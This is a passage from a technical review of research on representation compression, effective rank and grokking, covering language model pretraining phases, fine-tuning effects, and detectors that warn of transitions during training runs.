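A network may therefore need spare directions during training, even if its final solution ends up using few. These results don't directly contradict Kazanskii's, because the rank limits applied from the first step, and Kazanskii also found that starting early didn't help on addition. In another test, Mehendale and Chopra used a gentler penalty on the singular values of the MLP's first layer. The penalty lowered the effective rank from 116 to 79 before grokking and delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Early compression, at least of weight matrices, is not enough to speed up generalization.

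### Blocking the fall in spectral entropy

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent compression. The first author, Truong Xuan Khanh, also wrote *At-Grok Is Not Converged*. They measured compression with H, the entropy of the variance shares divided by its maximum, ln d, so H ranges from 0 to 1. Effective rank equals d^H. In their one-layer transformer with 128 units, H started at about 0.78 (effective rank 44) and averaged 0.609 (effective rank 19) when test accuracy on addition modulo 97 reached 99%.

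They propose 0.609 as a critical threshold and estimate the number of steps left until grokking as

245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

The formula predicts about 4,700 more steps at H = 0.70 and about 1,300 at H = 0.65. It accounts for 54% of the variation, and the margin of error for a single run is about ±6,000 steps. Truong and colleagues show that it beats predictors such as the size of the weights. They did not compare it with the number of steps already taken, which would be a natural comparison because H falls steadily during training.

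The threshold also can't be a point that every network crosses before it groks. The threshold, 0.609, is the average value of H at the grokking step, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If H falls steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. The paper reports that H fell below the threshold in every run, on average 1,020 steps before grokking, but that lead time comes from a different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. The threshold also depends on the task, and was 0.655 for combining permutations.

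To block compression, Truong and colleagues mixed a little of one example's representation into another's during training:

mixed representation = 0.9 × own representation + 0.1 × that of the next example.

The network had to give the right answer from both the original and the mixed version. All ten runs with mixing still grokked, at step 19,420 on average instead of 14,360. The paper reports a delay of 5,020 steps, but these averages differ by 5,060. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The p-value was 0.044 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test.

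To test whether mixing caused the delay by changing the size of the weights, they repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match their size in the ordinary runs. Of 30 runs, 28 grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than without mixing (d = 1.55, p = 0.00005). They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the size of the weights, is the main driver of generalization here.

This control did not include a group with rescaling but without mixing. The delay was about 3,200 steps longer with both than with mixing alone, so rescaling may slow down grokking by itself.

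A more basic problem is that mixing doesn't directly keep the entropy high. Two randomly paired examples have nearly uncorrelated representations, so the covariance of the mixed representations is about

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

times the original covariance. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the variance shares and the entropy unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only indirectly, through what the network learns. Its direct effect is to make the task harder, and a harder task could delay grokking whatever happens to the dimension. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the gradients could confound the result, and they call their evidence "interventional" rather than fully causal.

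All ten mixed runs grokked, which also counts against the threshold. According to the paper, mixing kept H from falling below 0.609. If that is true of each run, networks can grok without crossing the threshold. If some runs crossed it and only the average stayed above, mixing failed to block compression in those runs.

The same study includes a case of strong compression without generalization. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, while test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The researchers suggest that MLPs, unlike attention layers, don't tend to form the wave-like features that solve the task. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kazanskii's MLPs and those of Mehendale and Chopra did grok on modular addition. The MLP in this study might have grokked with more training, as Kazanskii's needed at least 250,000 steps without the penalty.

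### Suppressing neural collapse

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks can generalize without tight class clusters. For every pair of classes, they divided the average scatter within the two classes by the squared distance between the class means, then summed the results. A low total means strong collapse.

They first tracked this measure in a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, over three runs of a million steps each. The measure began to fall while the network was still memorizing, and fell sharply when generalization began. Sakamoto and Sato attribute this result to class means moving apart.

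For the intervention, Han and colleagues switched to a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. They subtracted 0.001 times the clustering measure from the loss, so training favoured loose clusters. After a brief initial drop, the measure rose for the rest of training instead of staying low. Accuracy on unseen images still reached about 78%, the same as without the intervention.

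The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, but the output layer computes only ten scores from them, so the scores depend on at most ten directions in the hidden layer's space. The representations of examples can vary widely along the other directions without affecting the network's answers.

This is good evidence that strong collapse is unnecessary on this task, at least for a network of modest accuracy. When Han and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped images to the training data and adapted the network to small images, accuracy rose to 94%, but the same intervention no longer prevented clustering. Making the intervention ten times stronger destabilized training. The experiment also doesn't show whether collapse is necessary for grokking, because it used a task on which networks normally generalize without a delay.

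They argue that generalization depends instead on *flatness*. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the training loss. In the grokking runs, their measure of sharpness stayed high during memorization and dropped when generalization began. They then trained networks with a term in the loss that favoured sharp solutions. Accuracy on unseen images fell from 78% to about 60% on CIFAR-10, and from about 43% to 38% for a vision transformer on 100 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy recovered after they removed the term partway through training.

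The evidence that flatness is necessary is weaker than it appears from these numbers. When the researchers removed the term, they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay, either of which could have helped the recovery. With a weaker version of the term, the CIFAR-10 network remained sharp by their measure, but its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. Their measure also increases with the size of the output weights and the uncertainty of the network's predictions, so favouring sharpness also favours large weights and uncertain predictions, which could reduce accuracy for reasons other than sharpness.

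Han and colleagues also prove that once the classes have fully collapsed, continued training with the standard loss leads to a flat solution. If flatness does promote generalization, collapse could help by leading training to such a solution.

### Which causal claim survives

Compression is not sufficient for generalization. The MLP trained by Truong and colleagues compressed to a small fraction of its initial effective rank without generalizing. Brown and colleagues' over-regularized image classifiers got worse on new images while their intrinsic dimension kept falling.

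A low-dimensional representation is also not necessary for generalization. If we add units that compute random functions of the input to one layer of a network that generalizes, and set the next layer's weights on those units to zero, the network gives the same answers as before, but the layer's participation ratio can be far higher. Some networks generalize even when later layers use many directions. Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs reached 100% test accuracy, but keeping their outputs within 10% of the original values required at least 122 of the 128 directions in the first layer's weights.

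In small MLPs on modular arithmetic, penalizing variance in the weaker directions can make grokking happen much sooner. This is solid evidence that the penalty helps in this setting, but weaker evidence that it helps by lowering the dimension. The final dimension had little influence on when the networks grokked, stronger weight decay gave much of the same benefit, and the penalty hurt wider transformers. The result also comes from a single author, with five or ten runs per setting and one fixed data split per task.

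A better test would start from networks with well-tuned weight decay and hold weight size and total activation variance fixed. One group would receive a penalty on its weakest directions, and another would receive an equally strong penalty on random directions. If only the first group grokked sooner, and did so in both transformers and MLPs, lower dimension would be a credible cause of the speedup.

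## Compression and expansion in language model training

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one small task by training on the same examples thousands of times. Language models learn many things at once from text that mostly appears only once during training, so it is not obvious whether their representations should compress as they learn, or what compression would mean.

### No single moment of generalization

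During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that a model can have a low loss on a passage it hasn't yet trained on, because it can combine what it learned from other passages. A low loss on the training text therefore reflects both memorization and generalization.

Testing is also harder. Loss on new text measures how well a model predicts the exact words, but users care whether it can answer a question or write working code. A pretrained model often needs some fine-tuning before it can attempt such tasks.

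Different skills also appear at different times. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or turning a verb into its "-ing" form and capitalizing it. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. Copying came first, simple operations on words came next, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. With fixed thresholds, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but it was not consistent when they dated each skill relative to the model's own best accuracy. A pretraining run thus has many onsets of generalization, and their order depends on how onset is defined.

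### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked two families of open models through pretraining, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's representation of the final token. The model predicts the next token from this representation, which can draw on the whole passage. They computed the effective rank, which is their eigenvalue-based version of RankMe, and the decay exponent α of the spectrum.

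The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases. It first collapsed rapidly during the short period at the start when the size of the training steps was still increasing. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from this period continued one prompt by repeating little more than the word "dark". The effective rank then grew two- to threefold. In the third phase, it declined again as the variance concentrated in the strongest directions. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and did not depend much on the number, length or source of the passages. The larger OLMo-2 model later went through further expansion and compression, so there may be more than three phases.

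To see what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared them with a lookup method called an ∞-gram model. It predicts the next token by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data and counting which tokens follow it. If the run occurs 200 times and "Paris" follows it 150 times, the method gives "Paris" a probability of 75%. They measured memorization by the rank correlation between the probabilities that the lookup method and the language model gave to the answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In five Pythia models, this correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or declined slightly.

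Accuracy on TriviaQA rose steeply at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression.

This only loosely resembles the sequence of memorization and cleanup in grokking. In 72% of cases, the lookup method matched a run of at most four tokens. Knowing what usually follows a common phrase also helps with new text, so the expansion phase involves a crude kind of generalization as well as the storage of examples. Conversely, the late gains on TriviaQA, which Li and colleagues attribute to better use of long contexts, could also come from storing more facts.

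They also report that SciQ accuracy was higher at checkpoints with lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. Two quantities that both trend over a long training run will usually correlate, so these correlations add little to what the curves already show.

Another of their experiments shows that compression in these models differs from compression in modular addition. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's representations, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about chance for four options. When they removed those ten directions, accuracy stayed at 85%. By contrast, the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed could do its whole task with about ten directions. A language model's strongest directions can hold a growing share of the variance while its answers still depend on the many weak ones.

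### Compression in a toy model

Li and colleagues studied a much simpler model to look for the cause of the phases. One matrix turns each input into a representation with d coordinates, and a second turns that representation into a score for each possible token.

Common tokens separate first. The representations then spread out, which makes the predictions of common tokens more confident and raises the effective rank. Rare tokens separate last. By then, all the available directions are in use, so the model has to reuse them. Most of the new information goes into the strongest direction, and the effective rank falls.

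The strength σᵢ of direction i (its singular value) changes at the rate

dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ,

where η is the step size and gᵢ measures how much growth in that direction would reduce the remaining errors. Strong directions therefore tend to grow faster. But this alone would not lower the effective rank. If two directions with strengths 4 and 2 both grow by half, they reach 6 and 3, and their shares of the variance stay at 80% and 20%. The rank falls only if gᵢ is also larger for the stronger direction.

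The compression phase disappeared when Li and colleagues removed either of two conditions that also hold in real language models: some tokens are much more common than others, and d is smaller than the number of tokens. It also disappeared when they replaced the standard loss function with squared error. The effective rank then rose to a plateau.

This explanation does not require the model to find a general rule. The equations contain no weight decay, which drives the cleanup phase in grokking. They also assume that learning about one input does not affect the output for another, which rules out generalization in the usual sense. If large models compress for the same reason, compression may accompany better performance simply because models learn rare tokens late. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational and note that the toy model leaves out most of what a transformer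 does.

### Fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make it useful. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank across three such stages in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | Rises |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer | Rises |
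| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored by an automatic check | Falls |

They suspect that supervised fine-tuning raises the rank because the model memorizes particular instructions, which would make it less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on a set of conversations released by Anthropic. After fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining had a lower loss on new conversations from that set, but a higher loss on those from another set, AlpacaFarm.

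The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare their answers to a set of test questions with those of the versions trained on Anthropic's data. The Anthropic-trained versions won 14% of the comparisons when the checkpoints had less pretraining, but only 9% when they had more pretraining and a higher effective rank. This is a trade-off between in-distribution gains and robustness. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining and did not directly control effective rank, and long pretraining could make a model fragile for other reasons.

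For preference training, they point to a mathematical similarity with contrastive learning, which trains a network to pull matching examples together and push others apart. Contrastive learning also raises the dimension of representations in image models.

Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning did better than the starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. More attempts give a model more chances to find solutions it rarely produces. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have strengthened common solutions at the expense of rare ones. Here, compression accompanied a narrower range of answers, which can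 be good or bad depending on the model's use.

### Local dimension during fine-tuning

In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues tracked a different measure, the average local intrinsic dimension of last-layer token representations, during two fine-tuning tasks and one grokking experiment.

In one task, a model had to track what a user wanted over the course of a conversation, such as the area and price range of a restaurant. The loss on validation conversations reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches and then rose, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But accuracy kept improving and the local dimension kept falling until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. The local dimension indicated the same stopping point when measured on the training data alone, so in this case it was a better guide than the validation loss and needed no extra labels.

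On the other task, recognizing seven emotions in dialogue, the model overfitted. Its local dimension dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then climbed to about 8 over the remaining seven passes. The validation loss rose strongly after the first pass. However, the score that counts every emotion equally kept improving until about the third pass, while the score that gives common emotions more weight declined after the second. The model was getting better at rare emotions and worse at common ones. Stopping when the dimension began to rise would have given up the gains on rare emotions. The final dimension was also well below the starting value, so comparing only the beginning and end would have suggested successful compression.

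To study grokking, Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of the addition table as training data. The local dimension of the training inputs rose over the first few thousand steps in every setting, then later dropped in the runs that generalized. With 10% or 15% of the table, the network did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the dimension stayed roughly flat after its initial rise. This is encouraging because the measurement distinguished the two outcomes without any test examples. Ruppik and colleagues say that the dimension predicts grokking, but the drop came as validation accuracy began to rise, not before. The fall in weight rank in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers had similar timing.

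They warn that the absolute values depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size, so only changes within one model are meaningful. The models in both fine-tuning tasks had little more than 100 million parameters and were far smaller than those in the pretraining studies.

### Expert pathways and local grokking

Li, Fan and Zhou looked for delayed generalization in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

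The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and four domains: mathematics, code, common-sense questions and chemistry. They counted a training text as memorized from the checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions. They grouped the texts by when the model memorized them and the questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then matched text groups to question groups by similarity of content.

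In the matched mathematics groups, accuracy jumped well after the loss on the related texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model memorized later. Li, Fan and Zhou call this *local grokking* because different parts of the data go through it at different times.

The jumps are sharp partly because of the method. Selecting questions that the model answers correctly from a certain checkpoint onwards guarantees that its accuracy on them jumps at that checkpoint. The delay is more informative, but only if the model learned to answer those questions from the matched texts.

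One study looked for a signal inside a mixture-of-experts model by recording the *pathway* of each text. For each layer, it listed the most heavily used experts until these accounted for 70% of the router's weight, and then joined the lists from all layers. The distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Early in pretraining, nearly all texts had the same pathway. The pathways diverged as the model memorized, then became more similar again, even though the loss no longer changed much. They converged most in the early layers and moved further apart in the final layer. A second measure showed that each text's pathway also became smoother from one layer to the next.

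Pathway distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the domain, while training and validation loss had weaker correlations that were inconsistent in sign. The pathway distance figures overstate the evidence, because the calculation includes only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise. There are at most ten of these, and almost any quantity that changes steadily would correlate strongly with accuracy across them. Several of the rank correlations for mathematics have exactly the values that four checkpoints with one tie would produce.

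Pathway distance measures whether inputs use the same parts of the network, whereas dimension describes how their representations are arranged. Two texts can pass through the same experts and still have representations that are far apart. Pathway distance also requires a model with experts, unlike effective rank, which one can compute for any network. But it compares individual texts, so a researcher can follow one group of data at a time.

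Li, Fan and Zhou do connect pathways to a kind of dimension in a theorem about one-layer models. Their bound on the error grows with

h₁/(h₁ + λ) + h₂/(h₂ + λ) + …,

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between inputs, based on their routing and the experts' functions, and λ is the strength of regularization. Each eigenvalue well above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and each one well below it adds almost nothing. The sum therefore counts how many independent patterns the model can easily fit. This is a dimension of the functions available to the model, and it need not match the dimension of its representations.

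### What one global number hides

If different data groups compress at different times, a single number for the whole model can miss all of it. Suppose half of the passages are about law and half about chemistry, and the two topics have the same mean and total variance but use perpendicular sets of directions. The effective rank of the whole sample is then

2 × √(rank for law × rank for chemistry).

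If the rank for law falls from 40 to 20 while the rank for chemistry rises from 20 to 40, the overall rank is 56.6 both before and after. A model could therefore find a simple rule in one subject and start memorizing in the other with no net change in the overall rank.

Real models can show differences this large between types of input. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on time series, which are sequences of measurements. The model's effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25, while it became much worse at predicting text. On time series, the rank fell only moderately, so the strongest compression in this experiment was a sign of forgetting.

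Effective dimension can also fall in some layers while rising in others. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) examines "hyperfitting", in which a language model trains on a small dataset until its training loss is close to zero. The effective dimension fell slightly in the middle layers (11 to 21) but rose by about 81 in layer 22. Measuring only the middle layers would therefore have shown compression, even though the average over layers rose.

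Generalization may be less stable than any of these measures imply. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints on prompts where following a simple pattern gives the wrong answer. In one, the answers to a series of sums are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model must solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores were stable throughout.

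These reversals differed between tasks. In a test with deliberately reversed labels, results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. Some differences between checkpoints persisted after further training. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to one checkpoint that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. The researchers did not measure dimension, so it is unknown whether dimension follows such reversals. A measure that declined smoothly through all three OLMo 3 checkpoints would not have shown the complete loss of the skill.

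### Larger and newer models

Evidence that effective rank changes in phases during pretraining covers models with up to 12 billion parameters. A newer pretraining experiment, *Logic Before Language* (2026), found a pattern consistent with expansion followed by compression, although the timing and size of the change differed between layers. Models first trained on formal logic compressed more strongly in the middle and later stages of language training.

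Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended the evidence to models with 32 billion parameters, but measured information instead of dimension. They scaled each representation to length 1, measured how the representations spread over a set of random reference directions, and estimated how much information they contained about the input tokens and the tokens that followed. In OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the following tokens first increased, and information about the input then decreased at about the time the loss began to level off.

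The 1-billion-parameter model expanded but did not compress meaningfully. Li and colleagues, using effective rank, found a compression phase in OLMo-2 models of that size, so the two measures give different results for the same model. Conklin and colleagues average over all layers, while Li and colleagues mainly use the last one, which may explain part of the difference. The information estimate is also a smoother version of the binning that caused problems in the tanh networks, so it reflects how tightly representations cluster at a chosen resolution.

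Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished open models. Models that kept less information about individual input tokens did somewhat better on six benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.38. The ratio of information about the following token to information about the input token was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.52. This supports the idea that performance depends on how much useful information a model retains per bit it keeps, rather than on compression alone.

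Wen and colleagues studied the open model Apertus at sizes up to 70 billion parameters, but tested only its behaviour. Except where researchers trained their own models, all of these studies depend on developers releasing intermediate checkpoints. The developers of the strongest commercial models do not release them, so outside researchers cannot check whether those models go through the same phases.

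## Using geometric measures as alarms during a training run

Most of the studies so far examined training curves after the runs had ended. Someone monitoring a run sees only the curve up to the current step and has to decide whether a change in it means that something is about to happen. Several researchers have built detectors for this, mostly for grokking, because its onset is easy to date. Most of these detectors track how tightly classes cluster, or how outputs, weights or losses change from step to step, and few measure the dimension of representations.

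### What an alarm needs

A geometric measure that correlates with an event can serve as an alarm only if someone sets the rule before the run starts, such as "warn when the participation ratio is 30% below its value at step 3,000". Once the event has happened, it is easy to find a threshold that the curve crossed beforehand. Truong and colleagues, for example, got their spectral entropy threshold by averaging the values from networks at the moment they grokked.

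The alarm also has to leave enough time to act, for instance to save a copy of the model or run compute-heavy tests. But if it comes too early, as Kazanskii's early collapse does, it doesn't help predict when the event it warns of will happen.

Even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false, because most of a training run is uneventful. Suppose a detector divides a run into 10,000 windows, and something important begins in 100 of them. If it catches 95% of these events and also goes off in 5% of the 9,900 quiet windows, it raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are true. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be true, and to about 0.1% for 90% of them to be true.

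Waiting for two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors in neighbouring windows were independent, this rule would catch 90% of events and go off in 0.25% of quiet windows, and 78% of its alarms would be correct. In practice, the cause of a false alarm often lasts longer than one window, so the gain is smaller.

Small experiments can't establish such low rates. A detector that raises no alarm in 15 quiet runs could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 18%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 quiet runs without an alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

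Finally, the detector has to outperform signals that take little compute, such as the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) or the loss and accuracy on held-out examples. An early proposal, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024), measured synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but its members don't carry separately. In a small network trained on addition modulo 97, synergy peaked early under weight decay of 0.1 and 2, which led to grokking, and stayed lower under weight decay of 10 and 50, which did not. But weight decay that strong shrinks weights throughout the network, so the weight norm might have separated the same runs. Clauw and colleagues trained five networks per setting and say the idea still needs statistical tests and a wider range of models.

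### Clusters in held-out representations

In *ILDR*, Golwala bases an alarm on the ratio

average squared distance between class means / average squared distance of examples from their own class mean.

This inter/intra-class distance ratio is close to the inverse of the variance ratio used to measure neural collapse, so it rises as class clusters tighten or move farther apart. Golwala computes it in the second-to-last layer on up to 1,500 held-out examples, every 100 steps. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one trial run and kept it fixed.

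The main test used a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. In all eight runs, the alarm came before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. An alarm based on a 25% drop in the weight norm came 450 steps too late on average.

The geometric alarm looks less useful when compared with held-out accuracy. In another experiment with five runs, Golwala recorded held-out accuracy 200 steps after each geometric alarm. It was 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99%, while guessing would give about 1%. An alarm set at 5% held-out accuracy would therefore have gone off at most 200 steps after the geometric one in each run, and possibly before it. On average, the geometric alarm went off 980 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%, so the accuracy alarm would have given most of that lead. Both alarms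 need the same labelled examples.

The weight norm also did better on a harder task. A larger transformer trained to combine permutations grokked at step 20,200. The geometric alarm came 14,800 steps before that, and the weight-norm alarm 12,600 steps before. Computing the geometric ratio every 100 steps added 41% overhead to training, compared with about 0.1% for the weight norm. Computing the ratio every 500 steps reduced its overhead to 8%.

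With more training data, the lead disappeared. The alarm came 500 steps after grokking when the network trained on 40% of the multiplication table, and at the same step as grokking when it trained on 50%. Golwala attributes this to representations reorganizing and accuracy rising almost simultaneously when data are plentiful. The choice of baseline also contributed, because these networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the baseline was taken at step 3,000, in the middle of the event. Anyone using this rule has to know in advance roughly which steps will come before grokking begins.

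Golwala also used the alarm to trigger changes in training. Cutting weight decay to a tenth when the alarm went off delayed grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented it in two of three runs. Golwala takes this as a sign that the ratio tracks a condition for generalization. But weight decay and learning rate affect grokking anyway, and the experiment did not test the same changes at other times.

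The largest gap in the evidence is that all the untouched runs grokked. The false alarm rate can't be estimated without runs that don't grok.

### A sudden change in the outputs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did test their detector on quiet runs. It uses only the network's outputs. At each step, it records the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarizes these values with 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. It then joins the quantiles from several consecutive steps into one list and fits a linear rule that predicts each list from the one before. The *residual* is the rule's error over a window of training, relative to the size of the data. It is small while the outputs change smoothly and large when their pattern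 of change breaks.

The experiments used two-layer transformers trained on modular addition with various strengths of weight decay. The final test used 17 runs with new random starts, of which five grokked and twelve did not. The residual-based score had an AUROC of about 0.93, which means that when each run that grokked was compared with each run that did not, the grokking run had the higher score in about 56 of the 60 pairs.

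AUROC measures how well a score ranks runs, but an alarm needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues compared several thresholds, each a multiple of the run's own baseline.

| Rule | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms in quiet runs, of 12 | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times baseline | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times baseline in two windows in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
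| Above 20 times baseline | 2 | 3 | |

They had chosen the middle rule beforehand. It gave ten alarms, six of them false. The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. The test favored the rule, because 29% of the runs grokked. If only 1% had grokked, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make fewer than 2% of the alarms true. On a different set of random starts, the rule rarely raised an alarm and caught no grokking runs.

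The weight norm was a much better predictor than the residual of which runs would grok. Across 22 runs, the maximum weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98, while the maximum residual had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The experiment's design may partly explain this difference, because the runs differed in weight decay, which acts directly on the weight norm. The norm could therefore reflect the training settings and not what the network had learned.

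The residual was better than the norm at showing when a run would change. With thresholds set to allow false alarms in half of the quiet runs in one group, the residual caught 75% of the grokking runs in another group, a median of about 270 steps in advance, while the norm caught none. Adding 1% noise to the weights also disturbed training about three times as much in windows with a high residual as in windows with a low one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the residual for finding stretches of training to examine more closely, but they say it is not a universal predictor of grokking.

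They also fed the detector hidden activations instead of output probabilities, and it didn't go off in any of four grokking runs. They attribute this to the detector's method, which was designed for one number per example, so the result doesn't show that the activations lack a signal.

### Signals in the training steps

A network's updates may also change character before its accuracy does. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured whether the order of two training steps matters. Take a copy of the network and train it for one step on a random batch A of examples and then one on batch B. Take another copy and use B first. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere, both copies would end up with the same weights. Where the loss surface curves, the first step changes the slope that the second step meets, and the copies end up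 apart. Xu's *commutator defect* is

distance between the two copies / (length of a step on A × length of a step on B).

The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that grokked, which covered four operations modulo 97, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

The defect also grew on two operations that the network never learned to generalize, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, reaching 30 to 50 times its early value. It grew at least 500-fold in every run that grokked, so the two groups are easy to tell apart at the end of training. But their curves overlapped early in training, when a warning would be most useful. A higher threshold would avoid these false alarms but give less advance warning. Training the four learnable operations without weight decay also produced a comparable rise without generalization. Xu concludes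 that growth in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

The formula suggests one reason for the false alarms. If the gradients on both batches shrink to a tenth while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the copies also shrinks to a tenth, but the product of the step lengths shrinks to a hundredth, so the defect rises tenfold. Gradients also shrink in networks that only memorize, so part of the rise may mean only that a network has fitted its training data.

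The alarm gave more warning when training was slower. At the lowest learning rate, networks took about 136,000 steps to grok, and the alarm came about 128,000 steps before that. At high learning rates, the defect rose at about the same time as test accuracy. After a warning in the first 5% of training, someone monitoring the run knows that something may change, but can't predict when without knowing how long similar runs take. The measurement also takes a lot of computation. Each sample of the defect needs four forward and backward passes through the network, and Xu takes the median of nine samples.

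The same study found a more selective signal in the spectrum of the last ten weight updates. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues narrowed before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It narrowed in only one of the 12 runs without weight decay, and that run grokked unusually late. This is encouraging, but weight decay again distinguished most of the runs that grokked from those that did not.

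*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tested a related detector on two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 71. The detector computes the spectrum of the changes in the first layer's weights over the last 20 epochs and goes off when the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third rises steeply. In networks whose hidden units square their input, it went off in all 15 grokking runs and in none of the 15 runs without weight decay. With the more common ReLU units, it went off in none of 15 runs, although those networks also grokked.

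Xu explains the difference by the shape of the updates. In the squaring network, similar features merge until the updates lie along two persistent directions, so the second eigenvalue is much larger than the third. In the ReLU network, a single direction dominates and the ratio between the next two eigenvalues stays low. The detector therefore responds to how one type of network consolidates its solution. Even in that type, it gives no advance warning, because it goes off a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy reaches 99%. It is also sensitive to window length, and with a window of ten epochs instead of 20, it missed two of three grokking runs and went off in all three quiet ones.

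The same paper shows how an alarm based on representations can mislead. At the start of training, all pairs of training examples have about equally similar representations in the squaring network. Xu measured how far the similarities departed from this uniform pattern. A threshold of 0.075 perfectly separated 15 runs that grokked from 15 that did not, and the grokking runs crossed it a median of 84 epochs before test accuracy reached 50%. But in 60 further runs with other moduli and amounts of data, the measure crossed the threshold every time, including in runs that never grokked. With ReLU units, it was above the threshold before training began. The measure detects that the representations have started to change, which also happens in networks that fail to generalize.

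### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer's *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* proposes a method that checks whether losses on different examples start to rise and fall together. This should happen when a network is learning a new skill that all those examples need, perhaps before the skill works well enough to lower those losses. The method is not specific to grokking.

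It starts from a fixed set of *probe examples*. At regular intervals during training, it records the loss on each of them, and over a sliding window of these records it computes the covariance matrix

C_ij = covariance of the losses on examples i and j.

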